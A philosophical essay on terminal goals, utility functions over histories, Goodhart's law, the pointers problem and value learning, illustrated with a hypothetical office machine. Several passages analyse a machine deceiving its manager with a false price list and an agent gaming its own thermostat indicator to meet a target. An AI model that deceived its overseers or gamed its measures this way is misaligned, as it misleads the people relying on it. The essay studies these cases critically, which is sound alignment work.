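Velleman credits the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson with the theory of value behind his account. In *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993), Anderson argues that we value persons, animals and things first, and states of affairs only because of the people and things in them. We respect and love people, feel affection for pets and admire paintings. A sick child's recovery matters because the child matters. Anderson was opposing the view, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Theory* attributes to many philosophers, that the things we call simply good are propositions or states of affairs.

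Anderson thinks this undermines consequentialism, the view that the right act is the one with the best outcome, because it tells people to maximise something whose value derives from something else. A consequentialist can agree that the outcomes matter because the child does, and reply that the best way to respond to the child's value is to bring about outcomes that are good for the child. They would then disagree about how to respond to value, since Anderson holds that different kinds of worth call for different responses, and that promoting is only one of them. For example, admiring a painting doesn't involve trying to get more paintings made.

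Anderson's view also reveals an ambiguity in the idea of a terminal goal. If she is right, a father who wants his child to do well "for the child's sake" doesn't want this purely for its own sake, because he wants it for the child. But his goal isn't instrumental either, because the child's doing well isn't a means to the child.

Setiya (2014), in *The Midlife Crisis*, argues that one thing can get its value from another without being a means to it, and he calls such value derivative but not instrumental. A wedding ring is valuable because it stands for a relationship, although it does nothing to produce the relationship. Similarly, people do things for the sake of a friendship, but they are trying to develop or sustain it only when it is fragile.

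So what an agent ultimately aims to bring about can differ from what it acts for the sake of. The father aims for the child to do well and hopes to get nothing further out of it, but he wants this for the child's sake. A utility function represents his final aim, and its numbers would be the same whatever his reason for having that aim.

### Activities that never finish

An agent can also lack a finishing point because of what it is doing rather than whom it is doing it for, as with standing concerns. In *How Schopenhauer’s Thought Can Illuminate a Midlife Crisis*, Setiya borrows a distinction from linguistics between telic and atelic activities. Telic activities, from the Greek *telos*, aim at a point where they are complete, such as teaching a class, getting married or earning a raise. Atelic activities, such as listening to music or parenting, have no such point. He told MIT News in *How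 philosophy can solve your midlife crisis* that nobody can "complete the project of hanging out with your friends".

Setiya uses the distinction against an argument of Arthur Schopenhauer's, which goes roughly like this:

1. Either you want things or you don't.
2. If you don't, your life is empty and boring.
3. If you do, you want outcomes that you haven't yet attained, and it is painful to want what you don't have.
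4. So life swings between pain and boredom.

The third step assumes that a desire must be for something still missing. This is close to treating every goal as a result to achieve, and atelic activities are counterexamples. Someone walking with a friend can want to be walking with that friend, even though they already are.

The same conduct can serve either kind of end. The blog post *The Meaning of Life; or, How to Avoid the Midlife Crisis* quotes Setiya's advice to pursue a common project "in order to spend time with friends", instead of the other way around. Two people restoring a boat might do the same work until it is finished. The one who wanted a boat then goes sailing, and the one who wanted to spend time with a friend looks for another boat to restore.

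Atelic ends are less of a threat than self-existent ends to the view that terminal goals are states of affairs. Spending time with friends is something that happens, and it can be expressed as "that I keep spending time with my friends." Atelic ends rule out only the narrower idea that a goal must be a *final* state, one that holds once the agent has finished.

*The Purpose of Purpose* says that the purpose of compassion exists beyond any specific instance of having compassion for a particular being. One way to understand this is to imagine a compassionate hermit who never meets anyone in need. The hermit never performs a compassionate act but would help if an injured person came to the door, so compassion can't be just the sum of such acts. On this reading, compassion is a way of ranking possible responses to possible sufferers, including ones who never appear. This ranking has content but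 no end point, like the setting on a thermostat.

### Giving a whole history a score

A decision theorist can accommodate much of this without changing the formula for expected utility. The formula needs outcomes, but an outcome can be a whole history (the starting state, the first act, the state that follows, the second act, and so on) rather than just the final state of the world. The theorist can then score "Keep treating her with respect", even though it describes no final state.

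Suppose the office machine needs the manager's approval for an order of 500 paperclips. It can show her the real price list, or a false one on which prices are about to double. She approves the order either way. Give each act 1 point if it treats her with respect and 0 if it doesn't:

| Step | Honest history | Deceptive history |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Shows her the real prices: 1 | Shows her false prices: 0 |
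| 2 | Lets her decide in her own time: 1 | Lets her decide in her own time: 1 |
| 3 | Places the order and files the real list: 1 | Places the order and swaps the false list for the real one: 0 |
| Total | 3 | 1 |

By the end of the week the manager has forgotten the figures, and the machine keeps no log. Both histories end in the same state, with 500 clips on order, the real list in the file, and a manager who remembers approving a purchase. Any utility function that looks only at final states must give the two histories the same number. In symbols, where *s* stands for a state, *a* for an act and *r* for the points an act earns, the function over histories is:

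U(s₀, a₁, s₁, a₂, s₂, a₃, s₃) = r(s₀, a₁) + r(s₁, a₂) + r(s₂, a₃)

This gives the honest history 3 and the deceptive one 1, so the machine has a reason to be honest that doesn't depend on the result.

If the scoring rule gave a point for every respectful act, the machine could raise its total by keeping the manager in polite conversation all afternoon. Kant's negative conception of a self-existent end suggests a better rule: subtract 1 for each act that wrongs her and give 0 for everything else. The honest history then scores 0, as does one in which the machine leaves her alone, and the deceptive history scores −2. The rule should also count only the machine's own acts. If it counted everyone's, the machine would score higher by lying to her once whenever that would stop two colleagues from lying to her.

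There is a further problem if the score also counts clips. Suppose each clip adds 0.01, and the false list would persuade the manager to order 800 clips instead of 500. The honest history scores 5 and the deceptive one scores 8 − 2 = 6, so by this measure the machine should deceive her. Kant would say that this function gives the manager a price, meaning that an equivalent can replace her, whereas a person has a dignity, which has no equivalent. Velleman explains that we need a common measure to choose between results because we can't produce them all, but that a self-existent end isn't one of the results we are choosing between.

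Increasing the penalty for wronging the manager only puts a higher price on her dignity. If a wrong subtracted a million points, the machine would still accept any risk of wronging her smaller than one in a hundred million to gain a single clip. It could instead rank histories by the wrongs they contain and use clips only to break ties, but no single utility number can express that ranking once probabilities are involved. The machine would also choose whatever was least likely to wrong her, however few clips that left, and the safest course might be never to speak to her. Many people would rather put a small price on dignity. That is a reason to doubt that dignity is absolute, but it doesn't show that Kant meant a very high price by it.

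### What the score explains

A utility function over histories can fit any behaviour, so the example doesn't show that respect was all along a goal about states of affairs that extend over time. AI Impacts, following the AI researcher Rohin Shah, makes this point about utility functions in *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), which discusses arguments that an agent must maximise expected utility or else lose things it values. In a standard example, someone prefers an apple to a pear, a pear to a quince, and a quince to an apple. They will pay a little for each swap, and end up with the fruit they started with and less money.

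This looks like a plain case of incoherence. But if utility can attach to whole histories, then perhaps the person values that exact sequence of swaps above everything else. An agent that lies on the ground twitching can be coherent in the same way. There is a recipe for producing the function:

U*(h) = 1 if h is the history that actually happened, and 0 otherwise

For a machine that has just deceived the manager, the recipe assigns 1 to the deceptive history and 0 to the honest one. The resulting function fits that machine as well as the other function fits an honest one. So the mere existence of a function over histories that matches an agent's conduct is no evidence that the agent has any purpose.

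The function for respect is better than U* if its point values are set before the agent acts. Someone who knows in advance that deceiving the manager loses a point can predict what the machine will do next month with a different supplier, and the prediction can turn out to be wrong. If they instead watched the machine first and then called whatever it did respectful, they would in effect be using U*, which nobody can write down until the conduct is over. U* also fails to rank the agent's options after a single departure from the history it favours, because every continuation then scores 0. AI Impacts thinks that an agent with muddled preferences, if it became more coherent, would be more likely to settle on a tidier version of what it already wanted than on a desire for one exact sequence of acts. That seems right, but it relies on a judgement about which functions are natural, and the mathematics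 doesn't supply that judgement.

A function with fixed point values can also capture differences that never show in an agent's conduct. The hermit and a callous recluse may live identical lives, but their functions give different scores to histories in which an injured traveller knocks. The stranger on the bus and the mother's son may both give up a seat for her, and both would let her stand if she changed her mind. But if another elderly lady wanted to sit, the stranger would still give up the seat, while the son might not.

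A utility function may still leave out one difference between agents. Velleman notes that someone can refrain from using other people for the sake of restraint itself, and not for theirs. We can imagine two agents who rank every possible history identically, one for the manager's sake and the other for the sake of a clean record. Any utility function that represents one also represents the other. It is enough to predict what they do, but it omits the reason why deceiving her subtracts a point, which is the part of the explanation that Velleman and Anderson care about most.

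The reason matters when somebody has to assign the points. Suppose the manager's colleagues ask the machine to keep her surprise party secret. Hiding the party deceives her, as the false price list did, but most people would not think it wrongs her. Someone who cared about the manager could work out the difference by thinking about what each deception does to her. The formula works with either score for the party, so whoever assigns the score must already understand what respecting her involves.

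## Does a goal point at the world or at the agent's idea of it?

The office machine can lose a point for deceiving the manager only if something in its memory stands for deception. Every agent that acts on a goal has a representation of it, whether an idea in a person's head or ones and zeros on a disk. This raises a doubt about purposes, because someone may start with a rich idea of what they want, such as kindness, and lose most of it when they turn it into a target that a machine can check.

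Since June 2024, the writer Nicolas Villarreal has used ideas from semiotics, the study of signs, to raise this doubt on his blog, *Pre-History of an Encounter*. He concludes that an agent with a coherent utility function can't pursue kindness at all, though he thinks people can because their goals work differently.

### Signs that stand for other signs

Villarreal calls a goal "fundamentally, an idea". It is a symbol for the last step of a plan, and the agent must be able to tell it apart from other symbols. A paperclip maker that couldn't distinguish "more clips than yesterday" from "the same number or fewer" would have no reason to make any.

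A sign consists of a signifier (such as a word), a signified (what the word stands for), and an operator (the rule connecting them). On a restaurant menu, "14" might be the signifier for noodle soup, and the operator is the rule that matches numbers to dishes. A first-order sign stands directly for something, as "chair" does for a chair. A higher-order sign stands for at least two other signs.

Villarreal's example is apple juice. Someone who knows what apples and juice are can combine the two ideas. Later, "apple juice" becomes just the name of a drink. "Apple" could come to mean pine cones, and "juice" could come to mean sweat, and people would still ask for the same drink by the same name. The higher-order sign has become a first-order one, which Villarreal calls sign function collapse. This is harmless in a shop that sells the right drink under the right name, but he argues that it is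 harmful when the sign is an agent's goal.

### Screwing the thermostat into place

In a simple thermostat, a strip of metal bends as it warms, until it closes a circuit and starts the air conditioner. The bend is a sign for the temperature, and the state of the circuit is a sign for cooling. The pairing "metal bent, air conditioner on" is a higher-order sign because it connects the two.

Suppose a clever agent takes this pairing as its goal and checks directly whether it holds. The agent can screw the metal into the bent position and attach it to an air conditioner that is already running. It has then reached its goal, but the bend no longer has anything to do with the temperature. Villarreal adds that the agent could make the same mistake without measuring anything, by picking "metal bent, air conditioner on" from a diagram of the thermostat.

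Villarreal thinks this underlies Goodhart's law, which says that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." For example, if the office manager rewards technicians for each repair request they close, the technicians have a reason to close requests without repairing anything. On his account, the number of closed requests was informative because of its links to other signs, such as working printers, and making the number a goal cuts those links. He gives human life as another example. Valuing life as a first-order sign would mean caring about a counter of the world's population, whereas people value life because they associate it with things like empathy and intimacy.

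He argues that utility functions force the collapse because they put everything into a single ranking. Someone who cares about both pizza and money has to rank combinations of the two, so two lists of signs become one. This step doesn't work, because ranking the combinations only adds a comparison between them. The entry "mushroom pizza, and 8 dollars left" still contains both facts, and the agent can check each one separately.

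Villarreal's account of how to pursue the pairing properly also has a problem. He says an agent that kept the higher-order sign intact would put a source of heat near the thermostat. The metal would bend because it was hot, and the air conditioner would start because the metal had bent, so each sign would still stand for what it stood for before. But people install thermostats to keep rooms comfortable, and running a heater against an air conditioner is a poor way to do that. An agent can therefore preserve all the connections between the signs and still defeat the purpose.

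### Kindness and things nobody has invented

Villarreal also claims that some goals can only be higher-order. Nobody has a complete list of kind acts. People learn what kindness is by associating many signs with one another and looking for patterns, and he thinks this process never reduces to one specific part of the world. An invention that doesn't exist yet can't have a first-order sign either, because there is nothing for the sign to stand for directly. "A theory of quantum gravity", for instance, describes whatever theory would fill a certain role in physics, rather than naming a particular theory.

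Villarreal illustrates the point with the myth of Pygmalion, a sculptor whose statue came to life. In his version, an inventor builds a clockwork automaton with plans for a nearly infinite number of situations, and a goddess makes a living copy of it, Galatea. The automaton tries to remove Galatea because she is in its way. To stop it, she must invent a means of control that neither of them already knows about. Villarreal thinks she could do this because she can take "something that would stop it" as a goal, while the automaton can only have specific outcomes as goals.

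However, the automaton differs from Galatea in another way too, because its inventor fixed its plans and its model of the world in advance. That is enough to explain why it never invents anything. It could gain the ability to form new plans without changing what kind of goal it has. A sloop that nobody has built yet could satisfy Quine's *de dicto* wish, and Galatea's goal has the same form:

I wish that ∃x (x is a device, and x stops the automaton)

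A utility function can represent this by giving 1 to every history in which some device stops the automaton and 0 to every other history. Nobody has to know beforehand what the device is.

A utility function for kindness can give higher numbers to kinder histories without listing kind acts, as long as something determines which histories are kinder. Villarreal is right that an easy measurement, such as counting smiles, wouldn't determine this, but a better rule might exist.

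Villarreal (2025), in *Superintelligence isn’t Approximated by a Rational Agent*, restates the argument without semiotics. He treats the higher-order goal as a function from inputs to outputs, where the agent doesn't yet know the inputs. He imagines a scientist who decides to search for alien life. The search could lead to an invasion, to peaceful contact, or to a Nobel prize and nothing else. The scientist ranks these results very differently, so the search has no fixed place in the ranking. Villarreal concludes that the scientist's preferences are incoherent, but that he needn't lose anything by having them.

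The example doesn't show incoherence, because the search is an action and the invasion is an outcome. Suppose an invasion has a utility of −1,000, peaceful contact 500, a prize 20 and staying at home 0. If searching leads to the first three outcomes with probabilities 0.01, 0.01 and 0.98, its expected utility is −10 + 5 + 19.6 = 14.6, so the scientist should search. If the probabilities are 0.03, 0.01 and 0.96, it is −30 + 5 + 19.2 = −5.8, so the scientist should stay at home. The change in probabilities reverses the preference between searching and staying at home, but the ranking of the outcomes stays the same.

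Villarreal anticipates the comparison with a lottery and rejects it, because the scientist has no information about which result is more likely and any average would be arbitrary. This is a difficulty for expected utility, but it concerns the scientist's beliefs rather than the goal. Someone with no idea how likely rain is has the same trouble deciding whether to carry an umbrella, even though staying dry is a concrete goal.

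He also suggests that the scientist may value the search itself, whatever the result. Searching is then an activity without an end point, and a utility function over histories can assign it value. Villarreal anticipates this in a footnote and answers that whether the choice fits some other, coherent function depends on how finely one distinguishes the scientist's options, and that the units are arbitrary. The same worry applies to any utility function over histories, so it isn't specific to abstract goals.

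### Whether signs have a fixed order

One commenter on Villarreal's posts objected that signs have no fixed order. Some mathematicians treat real numbers as basic objects, while others define them as relations on rational numbers. Equality can be a plain relation, "A is the same object as B", or a statement about all properties, "A and B have all the same properties". If one concept can have several orders, then a higher-order goal may have a lower-order equivalent.

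Villarreal answered that these are different signs that share a signifier. Someone can know one of them without knowing the other, so they don't carry the same information. He is right about that, and Frege would say the two definitions differ in sense. But a difference in sense doesn't always change what would satisfy a goal. For example, a photograph of the evening star is also a photograph of the morning star, whether or not the photographer knows it.

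The apple juice example can test whether collapse loses anything that a utility function can't represent. Suppose one agent has a utility of 1 for getting a bottle that bears the name "apple juice", and another has a utility of 1 for getting a bottle that contains the juice of apples. Both want the same bottles as long as the labels are right. If a shop puts the name on a drink made from pine cones, the first agent scores 1 for buying it and the second scores 0. So if some possible outcome would satisfy a higher-order sign but not its replacement, or the reverse, a utility function can give that outcome a different number under each. If there is no such outcome, the replacement hasn't changed what would satisfy the goal, though the agent may not notice that the two are equivalent.

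Another commenter suggested judging a goal from outside the agent's own model. Villarreal had described an agent that learns to find yellow cheese in a maze and then, when the cheese is white, often goes after yellow things instead. The commenter pointed out that one could describe this agent as wanting to win the game or as wanting to be close to yellow pixels, depending on what one assumes about agents. For safety, people care about how they themselves would describe the goal, however complicated it is inside the machine. A smarter agent could also have a much richer idea of the cheese with the same goal.

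Villarreal replied that the human description only expresses the goal at one moment, with the associations people have then. (He argues separately that a goal's meaning must change as the agent learns.) But people can use a description to predict behaviour even if its associations later shift. An observer who says that the agent follows yellow things predicts that it will ignore white cheese, and an experiment can test this.

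### The stored goal and what it is about

Much of the dispute depends on an ambiguity in the word "goal". Philosophers of mind distinguish the vehicle of a representation from its content. Egan, in *How to Think about Mental Content*, describes a vehicle as a physical state or structure that has causal powers and produces behaviour. The content is what the vehicle means. *What the hell is a representation, anyway* gives the example of a map, on which the lines are the vehicles and the territory is the content. It applies the same distinction to a neural network that classifies images, where the content might be a dog's head and the vehicle is some aspect of the network.

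Villarreal says that a goal is a sign inside the agent. That is true of how the agent represents the goal, but it doesn't follow that the goal is about a sign. In the comments on *Superintelligence isn't Approximated by a Rational Agent*, a critic expected an agent's preferences to be about states of the world, not the data from which the agent estimates those states. Villarreal replied that nobody can rank states of the world, only symbolic representations of them. But an agent can use symbols to rank outcomes that are not symbols, just as someone can use a written address to send a letter to a house. Merricks made a similar point when he said that wanting his children to flourish isn't wanting a proposition.

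Vehicles can also have different kinds of content. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Mental Representation* distinguishes indicative content, which informs, from imperative content, which directs a system to do something. In a thermostat, the bend in the metal indicates that the room is warm, and the setting on the dial directs the thermostat to keep the room at a certain temperature. Villarreal's clever agent makes the indicator its target, which is a mistake about content that an agent could make with a sign of any order.

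Suppose an office thermostat starts the air conditioner at 22°C, and it is 28°C outside. If the air conditioner never switches off, it cools the room to 14°C. The room counts as cool at 23°C or below. An agent in charge of the thermostat could have any of three goals: that the metal in the thermostat is bent, that the room is cool, or that the occupant is comfortable.

| What happens | Metal is bent | Room is cool | Occupant is comfortable |
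|---|---|---|---|
| The agent leaves the thermostat alone | Some of the time | Yes, at about 22°C | Yes |
| It screws the metal into the bent position | Yes | Yes, at 14°C | No |
| It does the same, but the air conditioner is broken | Yes | No, at 28°C | No |

The screw guarantees that the metal is bent, but it cools the room only if the air conditioner works, and it doesn't make the occupant comfortable in either case. An agent that wanted the occupant to be comfortable would have no reason to use the screw.

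The formula for expected utility gives the same answer. Suppose the metal is bent half of the time when the agent leaves it alone. If utility is the share of the time that the metal is bent, screwing it down scores 1 and leaving it alone scores 0.5. Now suppose utility is 1 when the occupant is comfortable and 0 when she isn't. If her chance of being comfortable is 0.05 with the metal screwed down and 0.9 without the screw, the agent should leave the metal alone.

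The agent may never directly observe the occupant's comfort, or even the temperature, but it can infer them. Suppose the metal strip has a 0.99 chance of being bent when the room is warm and a 0.02 chance when it is cool. Seeing a bent strip then multiplies the odds that the room is warm by 0.99 / 0.02 = 49.5. Once the agent has screwed the strip down, it is bent whatever the temperature, so seeing it bent multiplies the odds by 1 / 1 = 1. In the agent's model, the bend is then no longer evidence of warmth, which is the loss that worried Villarreal. Since the agent's utility depends on the room or the occupant, it gains nothing by breaking its own indicator.

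This suggests a simpler account of Goodhart's law: a measure can change without the thing it measures changing, and an agent rewarded for the measure may have a reason to make that happen. The thing measured can be concrete. If the office machine estimates the number of clips in a box by weight, and its goal is a high reading on the scales, it can put a stone in the box. Villarreal might say that the number of clips must be a higher-order sign, because people connect it with other signs besides the weight. But then a chair is also higher-order, because people recognise chairs by both sight and touch. If so, utility functions over ordinary objects are already about higher-order things, and his contrast between the two kinds of goal disappears.

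### What makes the bend about heat

The reworked example assumes that each goal has a definite content, but philosophers disagree about what determines that content. Both heat and a screw can bend the metal, so they need to explain why the bend stands for heat and not for heat-or-a-screw. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content*, Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem. In his version, both dogs and blows to the head can cause a certain thought, and the problem is to explain why that thought is about dogs.

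Fred Dretske answered that the metal stands for heat because its function in the thermostat is to respond to heat, whereas a screw merely interferes with that function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* describes a family of such theories, which hold that a representation's content depends at least partly on functions, such as those of the systems that use it. An agent can want a purpose, but if such a theory is right, a purpose in the sense of a function can also help determine what the agent's goal is about. The achievement argument leaves out this second role.

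But function doesn't always settle exactly what a state represents. A frog that snaps at flies will also snap at pellets from a toy gun, and philosophers disagree about whether its inner state stands for a fly, for food, or for a small dark moving thing. The thermostat's dial has a similar problem, since people use it both to keep the room cool and to keep the person in it comfortable.

Egan would call this search for the one true content a mistake. According to Mace and Roskies in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, she treats vehicles as real in her 2025 book, *Deflating Mental Representation*, but takes a pragmatic view of content and denies that representation is a substantive relation. They find this combination uneasy. Even if Egan is right, some descriptions of a goal predict behaviour better than others. An ordinary thermostat keeps cooling the room to 22°C even when the occupant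 is shivering with a chill, so "keep the occupant comfortable" describes its goal poorly, even though somebody bought it for her comfort.

### The pointers problem

An agent that infers comfort needs a variable for comfort in its model of the world. The AI researcher John Wentworth (2020), in *The Pointers Problem*, asks what happens when the variable is in a person's model and a machine has to act on it. He represents the person as an agent that maximises expected utility and has a model of causes and effects. Most of the variables in this model are latent, meaning that the person infers them and doesn't observe them directly. Trees, cars and other people's feelings are latent in this sense, because the eyes receive only light. In symbols, the person chooses the action A that maximises

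E[ u(Z) | A ]

where Z stands for the latent variables, u is the person's utility function and E is the average over what the person thinks might happen.

The person cares about the true values of these variables, not only their own estimates. They want strangers to be happy even if they never find out, and they want a smile to be a sign of pleasure rather than a grimace. Their model doesn't have to include every detail in advance, so they can value the happiness of people they have never thought about.

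Wentworth imagines a machine that shows someone pictures of possible worlds and has them rank the worlds. In one world, a genocide is taking place in an obscure country. The person would hate that world, but the pictures don't show the killing, so the person ranks it as highly as the others. When a picture includes a news report about mass graves, the person ranks that world low. The machine may infer that people prefer an unreported genocide to a reported one. This is another case of Goodhart's law, with the person's judgement as the measure.

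Asking the person to rank the machine's actions doesn't solve the problem, because they can't work out all the effects of each action, their model may predict the effects wrongly, and the action may not fit into their model at all. For example, someone who lived before modern science may have had no way to think about genetic engineering. Watching what the person does isn't enough either, because we can't learn from their choices how much they value the happiness of people those choices never affect.

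The machine could adopt the person's model, but then it would repeat the person's mistakes about the world. If it uses a better model of its own, that model may have no variable for what the person cares about. Wentworth's pointers problem is to find what, if anything, the variables in the person's model correspond to in the world or in another model, and to say what "correspond" means. Wentworth is fairly hopeful about some variables, because even an alien could notice that trees form a repeating pattern and that examining one tree tells you something about the others.

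He is less hopeful about ghosts. If a person values the happiness of ghosts, and there are none, it is unclear what a helpful machine should do. Wentworth says that it is a "type error" to talk about his values actually being satisfied, because they are defined within a model and may make no sense outside it. That goes too far, and the ghosts show why. The wish could have either of these contents:

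- Some ghost is happy: ∃x (x is a ghost, and x is happy)
- Every ghost is happy: ∀x (if x is a ghost, then x is happy)

In a world without ghosts, the first is false and the second is true, whatever anyone does. On either reading, every action gets the same utility, so the wish gives the machine nothing to do. It fails the test that a goal must rank an agent's options, but it has a satisfaction condition, so it isn't a category error. (If the ghosts were at the centre of the person's morality, working out what they should care about instead would be much harder.)

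### Two diagnoses

Villarreal and Wentworth both think that people's goals depend on concepts in their minds, and that a machine will go wrong if it replaces such a concept with something easy to check. Villarreal blames the use of a utility function, but Wentworth assumes from the start that the person has one and still finds it hard to say what its variables stand for.

Suppose the manager asks the office machine to stop the room from getting stuffy. The machine's model has variables for carbon dioxide, temperature and the movement of air, but none for stuffiness. The manager's utility function could be as simple as this:

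U = 0 if the room is stuffy, and 1 otherwise

The goal of keeping a room from getting stuffy is coherent, but the machine needs a rule that connects "stuffy" to its own variables. One rule could be that a room is stuffy if its air has more than 1,000 parts per million of carbon dioxide, and another that it is stuffy if the air hardly moves. If the fan is on and the carbon dioxide is at 1,400 parts per million, a machine with the first rule opens a window and a machine with the second leaves it shut.

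Calling stuffiness a higher-order sign doesn't help us choose between the rules. Villarreal could fairly object that either rule, once the machine treats it as final, leaves out other things the manager associates with stuffiness, such as a headache by three o'clock. But a rule can include headaches too, or the machine can treat stuffiness as a variable it infers from all these signs without being certain of any of them.

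So a utility function over inferred variables can express the goal of doing what the manager means, provided the variables stand for the right things. That is a big condition, because the numbers in a utility function don't determine what its variables stand for. Two machines could both give 0 to "stuffy" and 1 to "not stuffy" and still make different choices about the window.

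## Can an agent have the goal of fulfilling a purpose it does not yet know?

When the manager asks for a room that isn't stuffy, she at least names what she cares about. Suppose she instead tells the office machine, "Fulfil your purpose, whatever it is." This instruction looks empty because it doesn't name anything to bring about. It also looks circular because she seems to be telling the machine to want whatever it wants.

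The instruction is circular if "purpose" means the machine's own terminal goal. If U is the machine's utility function, the instruction then amounts to this:

U(O) = U(O) for every outcome O

Every utility function satisfies the equation, so the instruction doesn't single one out. A machine that already had the goal of making paperclips could follow the instruction by making them, but it would have made them anyway. A machine with no other goal would have no way to choose what to do, because its only goal would be to follow that instruction.

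The circularity disappears if "purpose" means a function or an intent that something other than the machine's goal determines. Perhaps the manager bought the machine to keep the office's records in order. She had that intent before anyone switched the machine on, and she would have had it even if the machine had a different goal. The machine then has a *de dicto* goal to do whatever fits the description "what she bought me for", and it can be wrong about what fits.

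The description "your purpose" may fit several things, or it may refer back to what the machine itself wants. If a factory built the machine to sort post and the manager bought it to look after records, the description is ambiguous until someone says whose intent counts. If she bought the machine only to see what it would choose to do, then doing what she intended means doing whatever it wants, which is circular.

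### The sealed envelope

*Machines learning values* (Petersen 2020) discusses an example from Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). Someone writes down some values, seals them in an envelope, and gives an AI the final goal of realising those values as fully as possible. The AI doesn't know what the values are, but it can guess from what people usually write and want that a request to reduce suffering is more likely than a request to cover every lake with plastic bags. Petersen adds that the AI would have little incentive to harm anyone while finding out, because it would think harm fairly likely to go against the values in the envelope.

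*Superintelligence 21*, a post for a reading group on Bostrom's book, compares an AI trying to fulfill a purpose it doesn't yet know to a person who wants to help a friend but doesn't know what she needs. The person acts on their best guess and tries to learn more about her situation, and few people would call their wish to help empty.

Bostrom's way of making the example precise adapts a proposal that Daniel Dewey made in *Learning What to Value* (2011). The agent starts with a pool of candidate utility functions and a rule about what counts as evidence for each. It then scores an act like this:

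EU(act) = Σ_O P(O | act) × [ Σ_U P(U | O) × U(O) ]

For each outcome, the agent works out how probable it is, given that outcome, that each candidate function U is the right one. The right function is the one that meets some fixed criterion, which in this example is the function that the note in the envelope describes. The agent multiplies each probability by the score that U gives the outcome, and adds up the results. In Petersen's illustration, an agent that is 3% confident in one function and 17% confident in another begins its sum with 0.03U₁ + 0.17U₂. The agent then averages these sums over the outcomes that the act might have, as in the ordinary formula for expected utility.

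### Whether to open it

Suppose the manager leaves the office machine an envelope and a room full of old invoices. The machine thinks there are three possibilities:

- A: the note asks it to shred the invoices (probability 0.5).
- B: the note asks it to keep every invoice safe (probability 0.2).
- The envelope is empty (probability 0.3).

The machine can shred at once, or it can read the note first and then follow it. Reading first has a value of 9 under either A or B because it causes a small delay. Shredding at once is worth 10 under A but −20 under B, because nobody can put the invoices back together. If the envelope is empty, every act has a value of 0.

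| | A (0.5) | B (0.2) | Empty (0.3) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shred at once | 10 | −20 | 0 | 5 − 4 + 0 = 1 |
| Read first | 9 | 9 | 0 | 4.5 + 1.8 + 0 = 6.3 |

The machine should read the note. Its goal guides this choice even though it doesn't yet know its purpose. The goal also has a satisfaction condition, since what the manager wrote determines whether shredding the invoices would fulfil it. Not knowing this condition is no more of a problem for the machine than it was for Bostrom's maker of 32 paperclips.

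The machine would have to be very sure of A to shred at once. Let p be the probability of A given that the envelope isn't empty. Shredding at once is better only if 10p − 20(1 − p) is more than 9, so p must be more than 29/30. At present p is 0.5/0.7, or about 0.71.

A commenter on *Superintelligence 21* doubted that averaging over goals would lead to useful behaviour, because an agent might do a little for each goal without committing to any. The commenter thought that children who infer an adult's goal assume the most likely one. A machine that did the same with the envelope would assume A and shred the invoices at once, since 10 is more than 9. Averaging works better here because it leads the machine to find out what the note asks for, rather than to shred half of the invoices. Finding out takes little effort, and shredding is irreversible.

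Reading is worthwhile only if the machine takes into account that its weights will change. *Value learners & wireheading* makes this point about a sandwich-delivery drone, which has to evaluate each action by the utility function it will have afterward, not the one it has now. If the office machine judged everything by its present mixture of A and B, reading the note couldn't change how it scores shredding and would only cause a delay. The formula avoids this mistake because each outcome includes what the machine has read by then, and the weights depend on the outcome.

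The scores also depend on how each utility function is scaled. Dividing a utility function by 100 doesn't change the choices of an agent that uses only that function. But if we divide only the payoffs under B by 100, shredding at once scores 5 − 0.04 = 4.96 and reading first scores 4.5 + 0.018 = 4.518, so the machine shreds at once. The note doesn't specify how much a unit of A is worth in units of B, so the designer has to decide that, as well as which functions to include in the pool. A participant in the reading group asked why anyone should expect the pool to include an adequate function. If the note contained an instruction to sort the invoices by date, and no function in the pool corresponded to it, reading the note wouldn't help.

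These are problems in building such an agent. They don't show that its goal lacks content, because someone choosing between two friends' conflicting requests would also need to compare how much each mattered.

### If the envelope is empty

The 0.3 probability of an empty envelope makes no difference to the machine's choice, because every act scores 0 if the envelope is empty. Even if the machine were 99% sure that the envelope was empty, it would still prefer reading, with an expected utility of 0.09 against about 0.014, as long as A remained two and a half times as likely as B.

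If the machine is certain that the envelope is empty, every act has an expected utility of 0. The goal then fails the test of ranking the machine's options, as the wish for happy ghosts did, and gives the machine no reason to shred the invoices, keep them, or do anything else. If the machine has another goal, such as saving electricity, it will choose based on that goal.

Another goal can also determine the machine's choice before it is certain that the envelope is empty. Suppose opening the envelope uses electricity that the machine values at 1 unit. At 99% confidence that the envelope is empty, reading it scores 0.09 − 1 = −0.91, so the machine does better not to open it. An agent can ignore the possibility that it has no purpose only when nothing else it cares about depends on the choice.

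One might object to the score of 0 because a machine with no purpose to fulfil hasn't fulfilled one, so perhaps its goal has been frustrated. The philosophers Kris McDaniel and Ben Bradley argue that some desires are cancelled rather than satisfied or frustrated. *Desires with Presuppositions* (2008), a blog post about their work, gives the example of a child who wants Santa to have a nice Christmas. There is no Santa, but it seems wrong to say the child's desire has been thwarted. Similarly, someone may want ice cream later if they still feel like it. If they stop feeling like it, going without is no disappointment.

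McDaniel and Bradley explain this by treating desire as a relation between a person and two propositions, one for what the person wants and one for the condition under which the desire applies. They compare it to a conditional bet, which nobody wins or loses if the condition isn't met. The machine's goal would apply only if the machine had a purpose, and the empty envelope would cancel the goal.

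Some desires that sound conditional do not work this way. The post considers someone who wants tea on condition that there is sugar, and suggests that this person really wants tea and sugar, so a lack of sugar thwarts the desire. The test is whether going without is bad from the person's own point of view. A machine could likewise want both to have a purpose and to fulfil it, and then an empty envelope would frustrate its goal. Or its goal could be that everything requested in the note happens, which is trivially met if there is no note, because nothing has been requested.

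These interpretations don't differ in what the machine should do about the invoices. Let *c* be the score of every act when the envelope is empty. Shredding at once scores 1 + 0.3*c* and reading first scores 6.3 + 0.3*c*. Reading first scores 5.3 more whether an empty envelope counts as a failure (say *c* = −10), a success (*c* = 10), or a cancellation (*c* = 0).

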